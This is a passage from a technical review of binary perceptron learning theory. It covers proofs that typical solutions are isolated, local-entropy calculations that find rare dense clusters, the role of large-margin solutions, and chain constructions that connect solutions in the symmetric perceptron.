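The last column is useful for anyone who wants to see the effect in a simulation. With 1,000 weights and 500 patterns, the formula gives 0.04 neighbouring solutions at a distance of one weight but about 800 at a distance of five. Huang and colleagues noted that solutions of finite networks may not be strictly isolated, and they saw this as the reason local search works on small networks.

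### The curve around one solution

The Franz-Parisi entropy is zero at d = 0, where the only solution is the reference itself. It peaks at the typical distance between two solutions, where it equals the entropy of the whole solution set.

Near d = 0, Huang and Kabashima found the same upward bend as in the pair curve. They concluded that no solutions exist within a minimal distance of the reference, and that this distance grows rapidly with α. At low densities the bend is too small to see numerically, so they worked out the slope in the limit of small distances. Leaving out a constant, it is

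ds/dd = -Aα/√d + ln(1/d)

where A is positive. The logarithm comes from the number of configurations, which grows quickly as one moves away from the reference. The term with the square root comes from the patterns. Both become infinite as d goes to zero, but 1/√d does so much faster than ln(1/d). For every positive α the slope at the reference is therefore minus infinity, and the entropy drops below zero straight away, which means that there are no solutions. Only with α exactly zero does the curve start upwards.

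Krauth and Mézard's 1989 calculation had already implied that typical solutions belong to groups whose entropy per weight is zero, with large distances between the groups. Such a group could still contain 2^√N solutions. Huang and his colleagues made the stronger prediction that each group is a single solution.

The entropy per weight can't establish this by itself. In the limit of large N, a solution with a dozen neighbours one weight away has the same curve as a solution with none, because a dozen solutions add nothing to the entropy per weight and the distance 1/N shrinks to zero. Ruling out such close neighbours requires a finer argument.

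### Why one weight affects so many patterns

In a perceptron with 10,001 weights and 5,000 patterns of random signs, the weighted sum for each pattern is an odd number, typically about 100 in magnitude. In a solution, all 5,000 sums are positive. If they are distributed like the positive half of a bell curve, about 80 of them equal 1, the smallest value allowed.

Changing the sign of one weight moves every sum by 2, up for about half of the patterns and down for the other half. About 40 of the 80 barely satisfied patterns therefore fall to -1, on the wrong side of the boundary. The new configuration is a solution only if all 80 move up, which has a probability of about 2^-80, or 10^-24, so almost certainly none of the 10,001 possible single-weight changes gives another solution. Changing a second weight to repair the damage puts the same patterns at risk again, along with those that the first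 change brought close to the boundary.

Gong and Li point out that the number of barely satisfied patterns grows like √N. The chance that a configuration one weight away is also a solution therefore falls like e^(-c√N), for some constant c.

This happens because every pattern involves every weight. In problems such as colouring a random graph, each variable takes part in only a few constraints, and some take part in none. Those can change freely, so every solution has exponentially many others around it. Variables in these problems freeze only above some positive density of constraints, and even then only some of them do. In the perceptron, all the weights of a typical solution are frozen at any positive density, which mathematicians call strong freezing.

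### A symmetric perceptron, and proofs for it

The first proofs concerned a modified model. Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019), in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*, required the weighted sum divided by √N to lie between -K and K, whereas the ordinary perceptron requires it to be positive. If W satisfies this condition, so does -W. The solutions of this symmetric perceptron therefore average to zero.

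The average number of solutions is then a good guide to the typical number, and the capacity follows from a one-line formula. If p is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between -K and K, the capacity is -ln 2/ln p, which is 1.816 for K = 1. (Aubin and colleagues proved the formula under a numerical hypothesis about the shape of one function.)

Aubin and colleagues studied the surroundings of a solution with a planted model, in which one picks a configuration W at random and then draws random patterns, keeping only those that W satisfies. W is therefore a solution by construction, and the other solutions near it are easy to count. The average number of solutions at distance d is the number of configurations there times (p_d/p)^P, where p_d is the probability that two configurations at distance d both satisfy a random pattern. The logarithm of this average again starts with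 a slope of minus infinity, which gave them evidence for frozen solutions without using replicas.

The missing step was to show that a planted solution resembles a typical one. The planted model generates each pattern set with a probability proportional to the number of solutions that set has, because each solution is another way to generate it. This bias is harmless if nearly all pattern sets have about the same number of solutions.

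Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, proved that they do, by adding the patterns one at a time. As long as the overlap between two random solutions is close to zero, the fraction of solutions that satisfy each new pattern is very close to p. The deviations are of order 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, and have random signs, so they largely cancel over αN steps. The logarithm of the number of solutions then stays within order ln N of the logarithm of the average number.

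This precision is enough, because in the planted model the chance of finding another solution too close to W is at most e^(-c√N). The bias can raise this chance by a factor of some power of N, but it still tends to zero as N grows. A typical solution is therefore isolated out to the distance at which the planted count becomes positive again. Perkins and Xu relied on the same kind of numerical assumption as Aubin and colleagues.

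Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) removed the assumption in the same month, in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*. They showed that Z divided by its average tends to a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is Gaussian with a finite spread). Any event with vanishing probability in the planted model therefore also has vanishing probability in the original, and vice versa. This directly implies that typical solutions are isolated at every density below capacity.

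Neither proof carries over to the ordinary perceptron. At zero margin, its planted model is the teacher-student setting, in which each pattern leans slightly towards the teacher once every pattern has the label +1. At α = 0.5, the squared length of the sum of all the patterns is 32 per cent greater than for purely random patterns, so the planted model is easy to tell apart from the purely random one. The two differ because Z is typically exponentially smaller than its average, so planting selects pattern sets that hardly ever occur otherwise.

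### The proof for the ordinary perceptron

In October 2026, Gong and Li proved isolation without comparing the two models. For every constraint density α > 0 and every margin, there are positive constants δ and c such that, in a large enough network, all but a fraction e^(-c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN changed weights, with probability at least 1 - e^(-c√N). The pattern entries can follow any distribution with mean zero and variance one, as long as they are independent. The theorem also covers the symmetric perceptron. It doesn't require knowing the storage capacity, since above capacity there are no solutions for it to apply to.

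The proof bounds the average share of solutions that have a close neighbour. This share is at most the sum, over all pairs W and W′ that differ in at most δN weights, of

⟨[W and W′ are both solutions] / Z⟩

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. The obstacle is the division by Z. The number of solutions depends on the same patterns that decide whether W and W′ are solutions, and for the ordinary perceptron nobody can control its fluctuations well enough.

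Gong and Li got round this by drawing the number of patterns from a Poisson distribution with mean P. If there are exactly 500 patterns and you learn that 200 of them rule out W, you know that the other 300 don't. With a Poisson number, the two counts are independent, so knowing that W is a solution (no pattern rules it out) gives you no information about the patterns that W satisfies.

Given that W is a solution, only the patterns that W satisfies affect W′ and Z. Each additional pattern can remove solutions but never create any. More patterns therefore make it less likely that W′ survives, and they make 1/Z larger. Two quantities that respond in opposite directions to the same independent variables are negatively correlated, by a result called the FKG inequality, so the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. This gives

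⟨[W and W′ are both solutions] / Z⟩ ≤ e^(-Pa) ⟨[W is a solution] / Z⟩

where a is the probability that a random pattern allows W and rules out W′.

The same inequality holds with W and W′ exchanged, and combining the two gives a factor e^(-PΔ/2), where Δ is the probability that a random pattern allows exactly one of the two configurations. The remaining average, ⟨[W is a solution]/Z⟩, is the probability that a solution drawn at random is W. These probabilities sum to at most 1 over all W, so the bound does not depend on Z. Replacing the Poisson number of patterns with exactly P multiplies the bound by at most 3√P.

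The last step is to estimate Δ for two configurations that differ in k weights. Their weighted sums have N - k terms in common, which typically add up to a value of size √N. The other k terms typically add up to a value of size √k, with opposite signs in the two sums. The sums fall on different sides of the boundary only if the shared part is within about √k of it, which happens with probability of order √(k/N). For Gaussian patterns and zero margin, Δ is exactly θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. This is about (2/π)√(k/N) when k is small compared with N.

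With P = αN patterns, the probability factor is e^(-c√(Nk)), with a new constant c. The number of configurations that differ from W in k weights is at most (eN/k)^k, whose logarithm is k ln(eN/k). The ratio of this logarithm to √(Nk) is √(k/N) ln(eN/k), which goes to zero as k/N does. When k/N is small enough, the probability factor therefore shrinks faster than the number of configurations grows.

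The table compares the two exponents for a million weights and 500,000 Gaussian patterns, at zero margin.

| Weights changed, k | Logarithm of the number of configurations | Exponent from the patterns, PΔ/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 159 |
| 100 | 1,018 | 1,592 |
| 300 | 2,730 | 2,757 |
| 1,000 | 7,903 | 5,034 |

For these numbers, the bound guarantees isolation out to about 300 weights, or 0.0003N. The annealed estimate for the same density is 0.002N, so the guaranteed distance is probably too short, largely because the proof halves the exponent. This hardly matters for the theorem, which only requires the distance to be some positive fraction of N.

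The share of exceptions, e^(-c√N), comes from the smallest distances. A configuration one weight away is a solution with a probability of that order, so Gong and Li expect that the bound can't be improved much. At distances proportional to N, the same argument gives an exponentially small share of exceptions. In particular, solutions with exponentially many others within distance δN make up an exponentially small share of all solutions.

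GPT-6, a language model from OpenAI, proposed the Poisson step. Gong and Li's first version, which GPT-6 also helped with, covered only Gaussian patterns and counted only the solutions with a non-negative overlap with the planted one.

### Isolated solutions and algorithms that work

Huang and Kabashima thought that isolation explained why learning with binary weights is hard. An algorithm that changes a few weights at a time can't move from one solution to another, and while searching for one it encounters far more configurations that still make a few errors and that no small change improves. Local search slows down as α grows, and the highest α it can reach falls as networks get larger. They concluded that reaching any fixed α in a large network takes exponential time.

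For the problem of colouring random graphs, researchers had proposed that efficient algorithms stop working at the density where typical solutions freeze. If the same rule held for the perceptron, whose typical solutions are frozen at every positive density, finding a solution would be infeasible at all of those densities.

But simple algorithms do find solutions. In 2006, Alfredo Braunstein and Riccardo Zecchina showed experimentally that message passing can solve large binary perceptrons at positive densities. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, list two methods that provably work. A majority-vote method by Jeong Han Kim and James Roche works for α below 0.005, and a later one, from *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024), works up to 0.1, which is 100,000 random labels for a million weights. Isolation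 therefore can't be a general barrier, though it might still contribute to the difficulty near the capacity of 0.833, where no efficient algorithm is known.

The proof of isolation means the conflict can't be explained by typical solutions being slightly less isolated at low densities. The remaining possibility is that the algorithms find atypical solutions. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that at low densities an efficient algorithm finds a solution in a rare, connected cluster that spans almost the whole cube. The Franz-Parisi entropy can't reveal such a cluster, because a reference solution drawn uniformly almost never falls inside it.

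## Finding the solutions that have the most neighbours

The algorithms that solve large binary perceptrons must be finding atypical solutions. To see what sets these solutions apart, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, used one of them as the reference W* and drew the entropy curve around it. They found an enormous number of other solutions close by. They then worked out how to calculate the curve around the solutions with the most neighbours without running an algorithm to find them.

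### Curves around an algorithm's solutions

The reference solutions came from SBPI, an algorithm that crudely simplifies message passing. It presents the patterns one at a time. For each weight, it keeps a hidden state with finitely many levels and adjusts that state using only information available at that weight. Its running time grows almost in proportion to network size. It can learn random labels up to α ≈ 0.69, and more elaborate related algorithms reach about 0.75.

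At α = 0.4, random walks from SBPI solutions in a network with 1,001 weights reached distances proportional to N. Each step changed one weight and had to end at another solution. A typical solution almost never allows even one such step.

The walks also gave an estimate of how fast the number of solutions grows from one distance to the next. Suppose that a solution k weights away from the start has, on average, 30 single changes leading to solutions k + 1 weights away, and that a solution at k + 1 has 10 leading back. These are the same links counted from opposite ends, so there must be three times as many solutions at k + 1 as at k. The estimated number of solutions at a fixed distance d increased exponentially with N. This is an underestimate because it leaves out every solution that no chain of single changes between solutions connects to the start.

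In a network with 10,001 weights, belief propagation with a coupling field towards the SBPI solution gives an entropy curve above the one from the random walks. Both curves lie far above the theoretical curve for a typical solution.

Belief propagation is approximate, but a test in the teacher-student setting makes it unlikely that it overestimates the entropy near every solution. The teacher is a typical solution, because given only the patterns and labels, every solution is equally likely to be the teacher. With 1,001 weights and α = 0.5, belief propagation reproduced the theoretical curve for typical solutions when the reference was the teacher, and gave a much higher curve when the reference was an SBPI solution. The method was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the references.

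### Giving crowded solutions more weight

To calculate the entropy curve around such solutions, Baldassi and colleagues changed the probability of drawing each reference. Let M(W*, d) be the number of solutions at distance d from the solution W*. They made the probability of W* proportional to

M(W*, d)^y

where the exponent y controls how much a crowded neighbourhood counts.

As y approaches 0, all solutions become equally likely, so the references are typical solutions. At y = 1, the weights add up to the number of pairs of solutions at distance d, which is the pair count of Huang and colleagues. At y = 2, they add up to the number of ways to pick a solution and then two solutions at distance d from it, possibly the same one twice. As y grows further, the solutions with the most neighbours dominate.

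Any positive y, however small, excludes solutions with no neighbours at distance d, because their weight 0^y is zero. The replica formulas nevertheless vary smoothly with y, and as y approaches zero they give the Franz-Parisi entropy, including the negative values that indicate isolation.

A value of y = 1 may not be enough. For example, suppose a network has a million lone solutions and one cluster of 100 solutions that are all close together. For simplicity, let M be the number of solutions within distance d of the reference, including the reference itself. Then M is 1 if the reference is a lone solution and 100 if it is in the cluster.

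| y | Total weight of the lone solutions | Total weight of the cluster | Chance of drawing a reference from the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 99% |

At y = 1, each member of the cluster is a hundred times as likely as a lone solution to be chosen, but lone solutions are ten thousand times as common. Counting pairs can therefore miss a dense cluster, just as using a typical reference does.

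In a large network, increasing y causes an abrupt switch from references that are lone solutions to references in the cluster. With e^(0.3N) lone solutions and a cluster of e^(0.1N) solutions, the total weights are e^(0.3N) and e^(0.1N(1+y)), which are equal at y = 2. Almost every reference is a lone solution below that value and a member of the cluster above it.

### Local entropy and the number of references

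The calculation starts from the free energy

F(d, y) = -(1/(Ny)) ⟨ln Σ_W* M(W*, d)^y⟩

where the sum runs over solutions and the angle brackets average over the patterns. The derivative of M^y with respect to y is M^y ln M, so

-∂(yF)/∂y = (1/N) ⟨Σ_W* M^y ln M / Σ_W* M^y⟩

The right-hand side is the local entropy, S_I, which is the average of (1/N) ln M over the reweighted references. The formula in the main text of the 2015 paper is missing the minus sign, so it would give every solution with many neighbours a negative local entropy. The paper's supplement and the review by Zecchina and Perrupato have the correct sign.

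A second entropy, S_E, counts the references themselves. If e^(N S_E) references dominate the sum and each has e^(N S_I) solutions around it, the sum is e^(N(S_E + y S_I)), and therefore

S_E = -yF - y S_I

The relation has the same form as s = f - xq for the coupling field, with y replacing x and the local entropy S_I replacing the overlap q. Raising y selects references that have more neighbours but are rarer, and S_E falls at a rate of y per unit increase in S_I.

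This can't go on forever, because eventually no references are left. Suppose that at a certain distance there are e^(N(0.3 - 5 S_I²)) solutions with local entropy S_I. For each y, the sum is largest at S_I = y/10.

| y | Local entropy S_I | Entropy of the references S_E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2.45 | 0.245 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | -0.15 |

For N = 1,000, the last row would correspond to e^-150 references, so there are none. The most crowded solutions in this example have a local entropy of 0.245, and increasing y beyond 2.45 can't produce more crowded ones.

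In the perceptron, Baldassi and colleagues found such a limiting value, y*, for every α and every distance, and they used it for all their curves. At y* the number of references no longer grows exponentially with N, but more than one remains, since the calculated overlap between two of them is below 1. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) uses a similar zero-entropy rule to look for dense groups of fixed points in a randomly connected recurrent network.

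The true maximum of the local entropy may be slightly higher than the value at y*. The calculation assumes replica symmetry, which fails for larger y, so Baldassi and colleagues thought their curves were probably lower bounds. They expected the corrections to be small and to affect only intermediate distances, because y* goes to infinity as d goes to zero.

### Dense regions at every density below capacity

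The replica calculation gives nine equations with nine unknowns for random labels, and thirteen for labels generated by a teacher. Baldassi and colleagues solved them numerically. At every α below the storage capacity, the local entropy of the best references is positive over a range of distances that begins at d = 0.

Close to d = 0, the curves for different α nearly coincide with the curve for α = 0, where every configuration is a solution. A dense region therefore contains almost as many solutions near its centre as it could, at least on a logarithmic scale. At d = 0.01, for example, the upper limit on the entropy is 0.056. A local entropy of 0.055 would be close to this limit, but with 10,000 weights it would mean that only one configuration in 22,000 at that distance is a solution.

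The dense regions shrink as α grows and disappear at the capacity. At large distances, the curve around the best reference joins the entropy of the whole solution set, because most of the solutions counted there are typical ones.

At α = 0.4, the calculated curve lies somewhat above the one that belief propagation gave for an SBPI solution. One reason is that the calculation uses the best reference for each distance, while the SBPI solution stays fixed. The experiment therefore supports the existence of dense regions but doesn't test the curve's exact height.

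Up to α ≈ 0.77 (or α ≈ 1.1 with a teacher), the local entropy rises steadily with distance until it reaches the entropy of the whole solution set. Above that density, parts of the replica-symmetric curves violate geometric limits, and Baldassi and colleagues suspected that the dense regions break apart.

Another version of the analysis allows the reference to be any configuration. Its results were very close to those for reference solutions. At short distances, the best reference is almost always a solution.

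### Fewer errors on new patterns

In the teacher-student setting, solutions with many neighbours also generalise better. For each α, Baldassi and colleagues calculated the overlap of the references with the teacher and converted it into an error rate on new patterns. References chosen for high local entropy at d = 0.025 make fewer errors than typical solutions. The error rates of SBPI solutions, measured on 100 solutions per α from networks with 10,001 weights, closely follow the curve for these references.

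Choosing references by their local entropy at larger distances reduces the error further, up to the distance where the local entropy equals the entropy of the whole solution set. Only the average over all solutions has a lower error than the references chosen at that distance.

A geometric argument makes this plausible. The teacher is a typical solution, so its overlap with another typical solution is q, the same as between any two typical solutions. For q = 0.5, a typical solution's error rate is arccos(0.5)/π, or 33 per cent. The average of the weights of a very large number of typical solutions has squared length qN, so the cosine of its angle with the teacher is q/√q = √q, about 0.71, and its error rate is 25 per cent. This average isn't a binary configuration, but a reference surrounded by very many solutions is presumably closer to it than an isolated one is.

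The agreement with SBPI is the more interesting result, because that algorithm does not explicitly maximise local entropy. But the setting is special in that the patterns are random and the student has exactly the same architecture as the rule it has to learn.

Baldassi and colleagues also trained multi-layer networks with binary weights on a less artificial task, classifying the MNIST images of handwritten digits, using an extension of a similar simple algorithm. The smallest network that learned all 60,000 training images misclassified about 2.4 per cent of the test images, and a larger one with roughly ten million weights misclassified 1.25 per cent. They then took a random walk away from the algorithm's solution, accepting only configurations that still classified every training image correctly. Along the walk, the density of solutions fell and the test error rose. This fits the theory,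 but doesn't show that the falling density caused the errors, because a walk away from a trained network might lose other useful properties too.

### Large margins at the centre of dense regions

The 2015 calculation did not show what the solutions in a dense region have in common. In *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021), Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues traced the dense regions to solutions with a large margin. A solution has margin κ if its weighted sum, divided by √N, is at least κ for every pattern (again with all labels set to +1).

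A margin protects a solution against changes in its weights. In a network with 10,001 weights and patterns of random signs, a margin of 0.4 means that every weighted sum is at least 41. Each changed weight moves a sum by 2, so any 20 weights can change without causing an error.

Most weight changes do much less damage than the worst ones. If a randomly chosen fraction d of the weights changes, each normalised sum is multiplied by 1 - 2d and shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2√d. A pattern at margin 0.4 is then misclassified with probability 2.4 per cent at d = 0.01 and about 10^-10 at d = 0.001. For a pattern at margin zero, the probability is one half however small d is. Near a solution with positive margin, the patterns therefore reduce the entropy very little, and the curve initially follows its upper limit.

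Baldassi and colleagues calculated a Franz-Parisi entropy with two margins. The reference is a typical solution among those with a given margin, while the solutions counted around it only need a margin of zero. At α = 0.5, the shape of the entropy curve depends on the reference's margin.

| Margin of the reference | Entropy curve around it |
|---|---|
| 0 | No solutions at short distances |
| Between 0 and about 0.03 | A small dense ball, then a gap without solutions, then distant solutions |
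| About 0.03 to 0.04 | Solutions at all distances, but with a dip beyond the ball |
| About 0.04 to 0.418 | A steady rise up to a distant maximum |

Solutions exist at this density for margins up to about 0.418, and a tenth of that is enough to remove the dip. With 10,001 weights, this smaller margin only requires every weighted sum to be at least 5 instead of at least 1.

As the margin increases, solutions become exponentially rarer and move closer together, but they remain isolated from others with the same margin. A typical solution with margin 0.2 has no other solution with that margin nearby, in agreement with Gong and Li's theorem, but it has exponentially many neighbours with smaller margins. Because the high-margin solutions are relatively close to one another, these neighbourhoods merge into a large dense region.

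High-margin solutions are much easier to analyse than the references of the 2015 calculation, because they come from an ordinary uniform distribution over solutions with a given margin. But they aren't exactly the same solutions. The curve around a typical solution with the largest possible margin stops rising steadily at α ≈ 0.73, compared with 0.77 for the reweighting. The thresholds differ mainly because the solution with the most neighbours need not be typical at any margin.

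An experiment suggests that the two kinds of solution are nevertheless similar. Baldassi and colleagues ran an algorithm designed to find dense regions on ten sets of 1,000 patterns each, using a network with 2,001 weights. They then used belief propagation with a coupling field to measure the entropy curve around each solution. The average curve was only slightly higher than the theoretical one for solutions with the largest margin.

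The whole account still depends on the replica method. Baldassi and colleagues checked whether a calculation with one step of replica symmetry breaking would change the curves. They found no different solution, but numerical difficulties limited the check at short distances.

### The symmetric perceptron at low density

More is possible in the symmetric perceptron, which requires every normalised weighted sum to lie between -K and K. In *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023) took a typical solution of a stricter problem, with a smaller K, as the reference and counted the solutions of the original problem around it. They studied the limit of small α, with K of order √(α/ln(1/α)).

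The simplest reference is the strictest one, whose weighted sums are practically zero on this scale. (At α = 0.01 the scale is about 0.05, while solutions exist for K down to about 10^-30.) Changing a fraction d of the weights turns each normalised sum into a Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of about 2√d, and it has to stay between -K and K. Now write

K = c √(α/ln(1/α)) and d = rα/(4 ln(1/α))

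so that c measures how loose the constraint is and r measures the distance. To leading order in small α, the annealed entropy around the reference is then

s/α = r/4 + ln p(c/√r)

where p(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between -u and u. The first term comes from the growing number of configurations, the second from the patterns. The table gives s/α for three values of c.

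| Rescaled distance r | c = 1.1 | c = 1.3 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | -0.003 | 0.057 | 0.091 |
| 1 | -0.067 | 0.035 | 0.107 |
| 2 | -0.074 | 0.057 | 0.159 |
| 4 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.396 |

For c = 1.1, the curve has a gap without solutions. For c = 1.3, the entropy stays positive but dips, and for c = 1.5 it rises throughout. The ordinary perceptron shows the same sequence as the margin of the reference grows. Barbier and colleagues found numerically that the gap closes at c ≈ 1.239 and the dip disappears at c ≈ 1.429. If the formulas for small α already apply at α = 0.01, these values correspond to K ≈ 0.058 and K ≈ 0.067.

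They proved that the annealed entropy gives the correct local entropy as α goes to zero, but only under an assumption. The second-moment method alone shows that the number of solutions is close to its average with a probability that may be exponentially small. The assumption is that the logarithm of this number is far from its own average with an even smaller probability, which forces the typical number to be close to the average number. Mathematicians have proved weaker statements of this kind for the symmetric perceptron, but not the assumption itself.

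The thresholds also require more precision than the theorem provides, because the entropies in the table have to be multiplied by α, and the error allowed in the proof shrinks more slowly than α. The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for the dense region inside it. Where the annealed entropy is negative, there are almost certainly no solutions, and this step doesn't need the assumption.

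Barbier and colleagues were interested in the thresholds because a steadily rising curve might mean that solutions are easy to find. An algorithm by Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer provably works when K is above a constant times √α. At low densities, that bound is much larger than the value of K at which the dip disappears. Nobody has determined whether an efficient algorithm exists for K between these two values or whether the shape of the curve is a poor guide to difficulty.

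They also resolved a puzzle about the replica method. One step of replica symmetry breaking should be able to count clusters of every size, including rare ones, because it weights each cluster by its number of solutions raised to a power. This power, called the Parisi parameter, plays much the same role as y. Yet in 2015 Baldassi and colleagues did not find the dense regions in the standard equations for the ordinary perceptron, even when they allowed the Parisi parameter to go outside its usual range of 0 to 1.

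In the symmetric perceptron, Barbier and colleagues found the clusters at values of the Parisi parameter far above 1. The number of clusters falls so steeply with size that the large ones dominate only when sizes are raised to a very large power. Parts of the curve relating number to size also aren't concave, so a calculation at a fixed Parisi parameter can't reach them. They had to readjust the parameter at every step, much as one fixes the distance and solves for the field when an entropy curve isn't concave. These cluster counts come from the replica method and haven't been proved.

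### A calculation without replicas

Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, returned to the ordinary perceptron with a different technique, fully lifted random duality theory. It compares the original problem with simpler random problems through a series of increasingly accurate levels. Stojnic lets the reference be any configuration and takes the exponent y to infinity to find the one with the most solutions at a given distance.

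At the second level, the local entropy at d = 0.005 is 0.0049 for α = 0.77 and 0.0015 for α = 0.78. With 10,000 weights, the number of solutions at this distance would drop from about e^49 to e^15. If every configuration were a solution, the entropy at this distance would be 0.031. The region in which nearly every configuration is a solution (on a logarithmic scale) must therefore have a radius much smaller than 0.005 when α is close to 0.77.

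The calculation also gives the coupling field needed to hold solutions at each distance from the reference. A positive field means the entropy rises with distance. At α = 0.77, the field is positive at every distance Stojnic examined. At α = 0.78, the field is 0.098 at d = 0.005, but below d ≈ 0.0035 no positive field produces the required distance, except perhaps extremely close to the reference. The entropy therefore stops rising steadily with distance at some α between 0.77 and 0.78, as in the replica calculation.

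The two methods that agree here are less independent than they look. Stojnic's equations become identical to the replica equations when two of the replica parameters are close to zero, and the two sets of curves almost coincide. The theorem behind Stojnic's calculation also takes its main assumptions from a companion paper. The numbers come from solving the second-level equations numerically, and Stojnic expects higher levels to change them slightly.

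## From many neighbours to connected paths

An entropy curve counts the solutions at each distance from a reference. It doesn't show whether a search that changes one or a few weights at a time could get from one solution to another by passing only through solutions. Suppose a network with four weights has eight solutions, and compare two possible sets of eight.

| Distance from ++++ | Ring | Two squares |
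|---|---|---|
| 0 | ++++ | ++++ |
| 1 | −+++, +++− | −+++, +−++ |
| 2 | −−++, ++−− | −−++, ++−− |
| 3 | −−−+, +−−− | −+−−, +−−− |
| 4 | −−−− | −−−− |

In the ring, eight single changes lead through all the solutions and back to the start. In the other set, the last two weights are either both + or both −, so moving from one square to the other requires changing both at once. Yet the counts are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 in both sets, whichever of the eight solutions is the reference, so neither an entropy curve nor a count of pairs can distinguish the two sets.

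### A connected cluster that spans the cube

Abbe and colleagues used the strictest definition of connection, in which each step along a path changes a single weight and every configuration on the path is a solution. A cluster is a set of solutions connected in this way, and its diameter is the largest distance between two of its members. They proved that the symmetric perceptron has a cluster of diameter N at low enough α, so a path of solutions leads from some configuration to its exact opposite. In the ordinary perceptron, the diameter is at least (1 - ε)N for any ε > 0 if α is below a limit that depends on ε.

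Their algorithm divides the weights into blocks and gives the first block arbitrary values. It sets each weight in the second block by a majority vote among the patterns' entries for that weight. Each pattern's entries therefore match the chosen weights slightly more than half the time, which raises that pattern's weighted sum. The algorithm sets later, much shorter blocks the same way, but counts only the patterns whose weighted sums are still too low. The procedure takes on the order of N² operations.

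The arbitrary first block makes a path possible. Reversing one of its weights and repeating the votes gives another solution, and Abbe and colleagues showed how to connect two such solutions by a path that changes one weight at a time. When α is small, the first block contains nearly all the weights, so reversing them one after another leads almost all the way across the cube. However, the densities are very low. At zero margin, the constants in the proof correspond to α = 1/10,000, where the first vote already uses about an eighth of the weights.

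The result proved closer to capacity is weaker. Nearly all solutions with a margin above the required one belong to clusters whose diameter is a positive fraction of N. Such clusters therefore exist at every α below capacity in the symmetric perceptron, and also in the ordinary one if the capacity varies continuously with the margin. But a cluster with a diameter of 0.001N, for example, may not help an algorithm that starts outside it.

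Solutions in these clusters are rare. Every member of a cluster with at least two solutions has a neighbour one weight away, and Gong and Li's isolation theorem shows that solutions with such a neighbour make up at most a fraction e^(-c√N) of the total.

### Building a chain of references

At higher densities the evidence comes from statistical physics, and so far mostly from the symmetric perceptron, whose normalised weighted sums have to lie between -K and K. Barbier (2024), in *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, first worked out what isolates a solution. Close to a planted solution the entropy is approximately

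s(d) = -d ln d - cα√d × [P(K) + P(-K)]

where P is the density of the solution's weighted sums at the two boundaries and c is a positive constant. As around a typical solution, the square root wins at short distances, so the entropy is negative there unless the density vanishes at both boundaries. Even an unusual solution is therefore isolated if it has the ordinary share of sums right next to a boundary.

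Barbier built a chain of solutions to find ones that are not isolated. It starts from a solution W_0 of a stricter problem, with a smaller K. The next link, W_1, is a random solution of the original problem at overlap m with W_0, where m is close to 1. W_2 is chosen in the same way with W_1 as the reference, and so on. The chain can continue as long as the log-number of solutions available for the next link is positive.

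This method repeats the Franz-Parisi construction at each step and shares its weakness: each solution in the chain is a typical neighbour of the previous one, whether or not the chain can continue from it. When each step changes a single weight and α = 0.5, the simplest chains reach zero overlap with W_0 only if K exceeds about √(0.91 ln N). For a million weights, this threshold is about 3.5, where a random configuration already satisfies all but about one pattern in 2,500. Solutions exist for K as low as 0.32. Monte Carlo simulations agreed with the prediction, although longer runs below the threshold also escaped from W_0, along paths with a more complicated pattern of overlaps.

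Barbier (2025), in *Finding the right path*, changed the weighting so that a solution counts for more if the chain can continue from it. This extends the reweighting that favours references with many neighbours: the neighbours must have neighbours too, and so must theirs. If every exponent in the reweighting is 1, the partition function is just the number of chains,

Z_chain = number of sequences W_0, W_1, …, W_k of solutions with overlap m between consecutive members

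For k = 1, this is the earlier count of pairs at one distance. Barbier then let m approach 1 while k grew. At m = 0.9995, each step changes 0.025 per cent of the weights. If the overlap shrinks by a factor of m per step, it falls to 0.1 after about 4,600 steps.

### A random walk between two walls

Counting chains requires a guess about the overlaps between links that are not next to each other. Barbier's no-memory assumption is that each link depends directly only on its immediate neighbours in the chain, which gives links j steps apart an overlap of m^j. Under this assumption, a pattern's normalised weighted sum w changes to mw plus a Gaussian number with variance 1 - m² from one link to the next. This is a random walk with a slight pull towards zero, and it has to stay between -K and K along the whole chain.

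The number of ways to continue from a given w is proportional to a function G(w), which for small steps satisfies

G″ - wG′ = -λG, with G = 0 at both walls

For K = 1 the solution is G = 1 - w², with λ = 2. At one end of a long chain, the density of the weighted sums is the usual bell curve multiplied by G. In the middle the chain has to continue in both directions, so the factor is G². The density therefore vanishes at the walls, as the formula for s(d) requires. At K = 1, a typical solution has 7.4 per cent of its weighted sums within 0.1 of a wall. The share is 1.0 per cent at the end of a chain and 0.16 per cent in the middle.

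Barbier describes the resulting set as star-shaped, with the ends of the chains on the outside, connected through a core of more robust solutions. For K = 1, each pattern eliminates a fraction 2(1 - m) of the chains at every step, but the average number of chains still grows. At α = 0.74 and m = 0.9995, the choice of which weights to change multiplies this number by e^(0.0023N) per step, while the patterns divide it by only e^(0.0007N).

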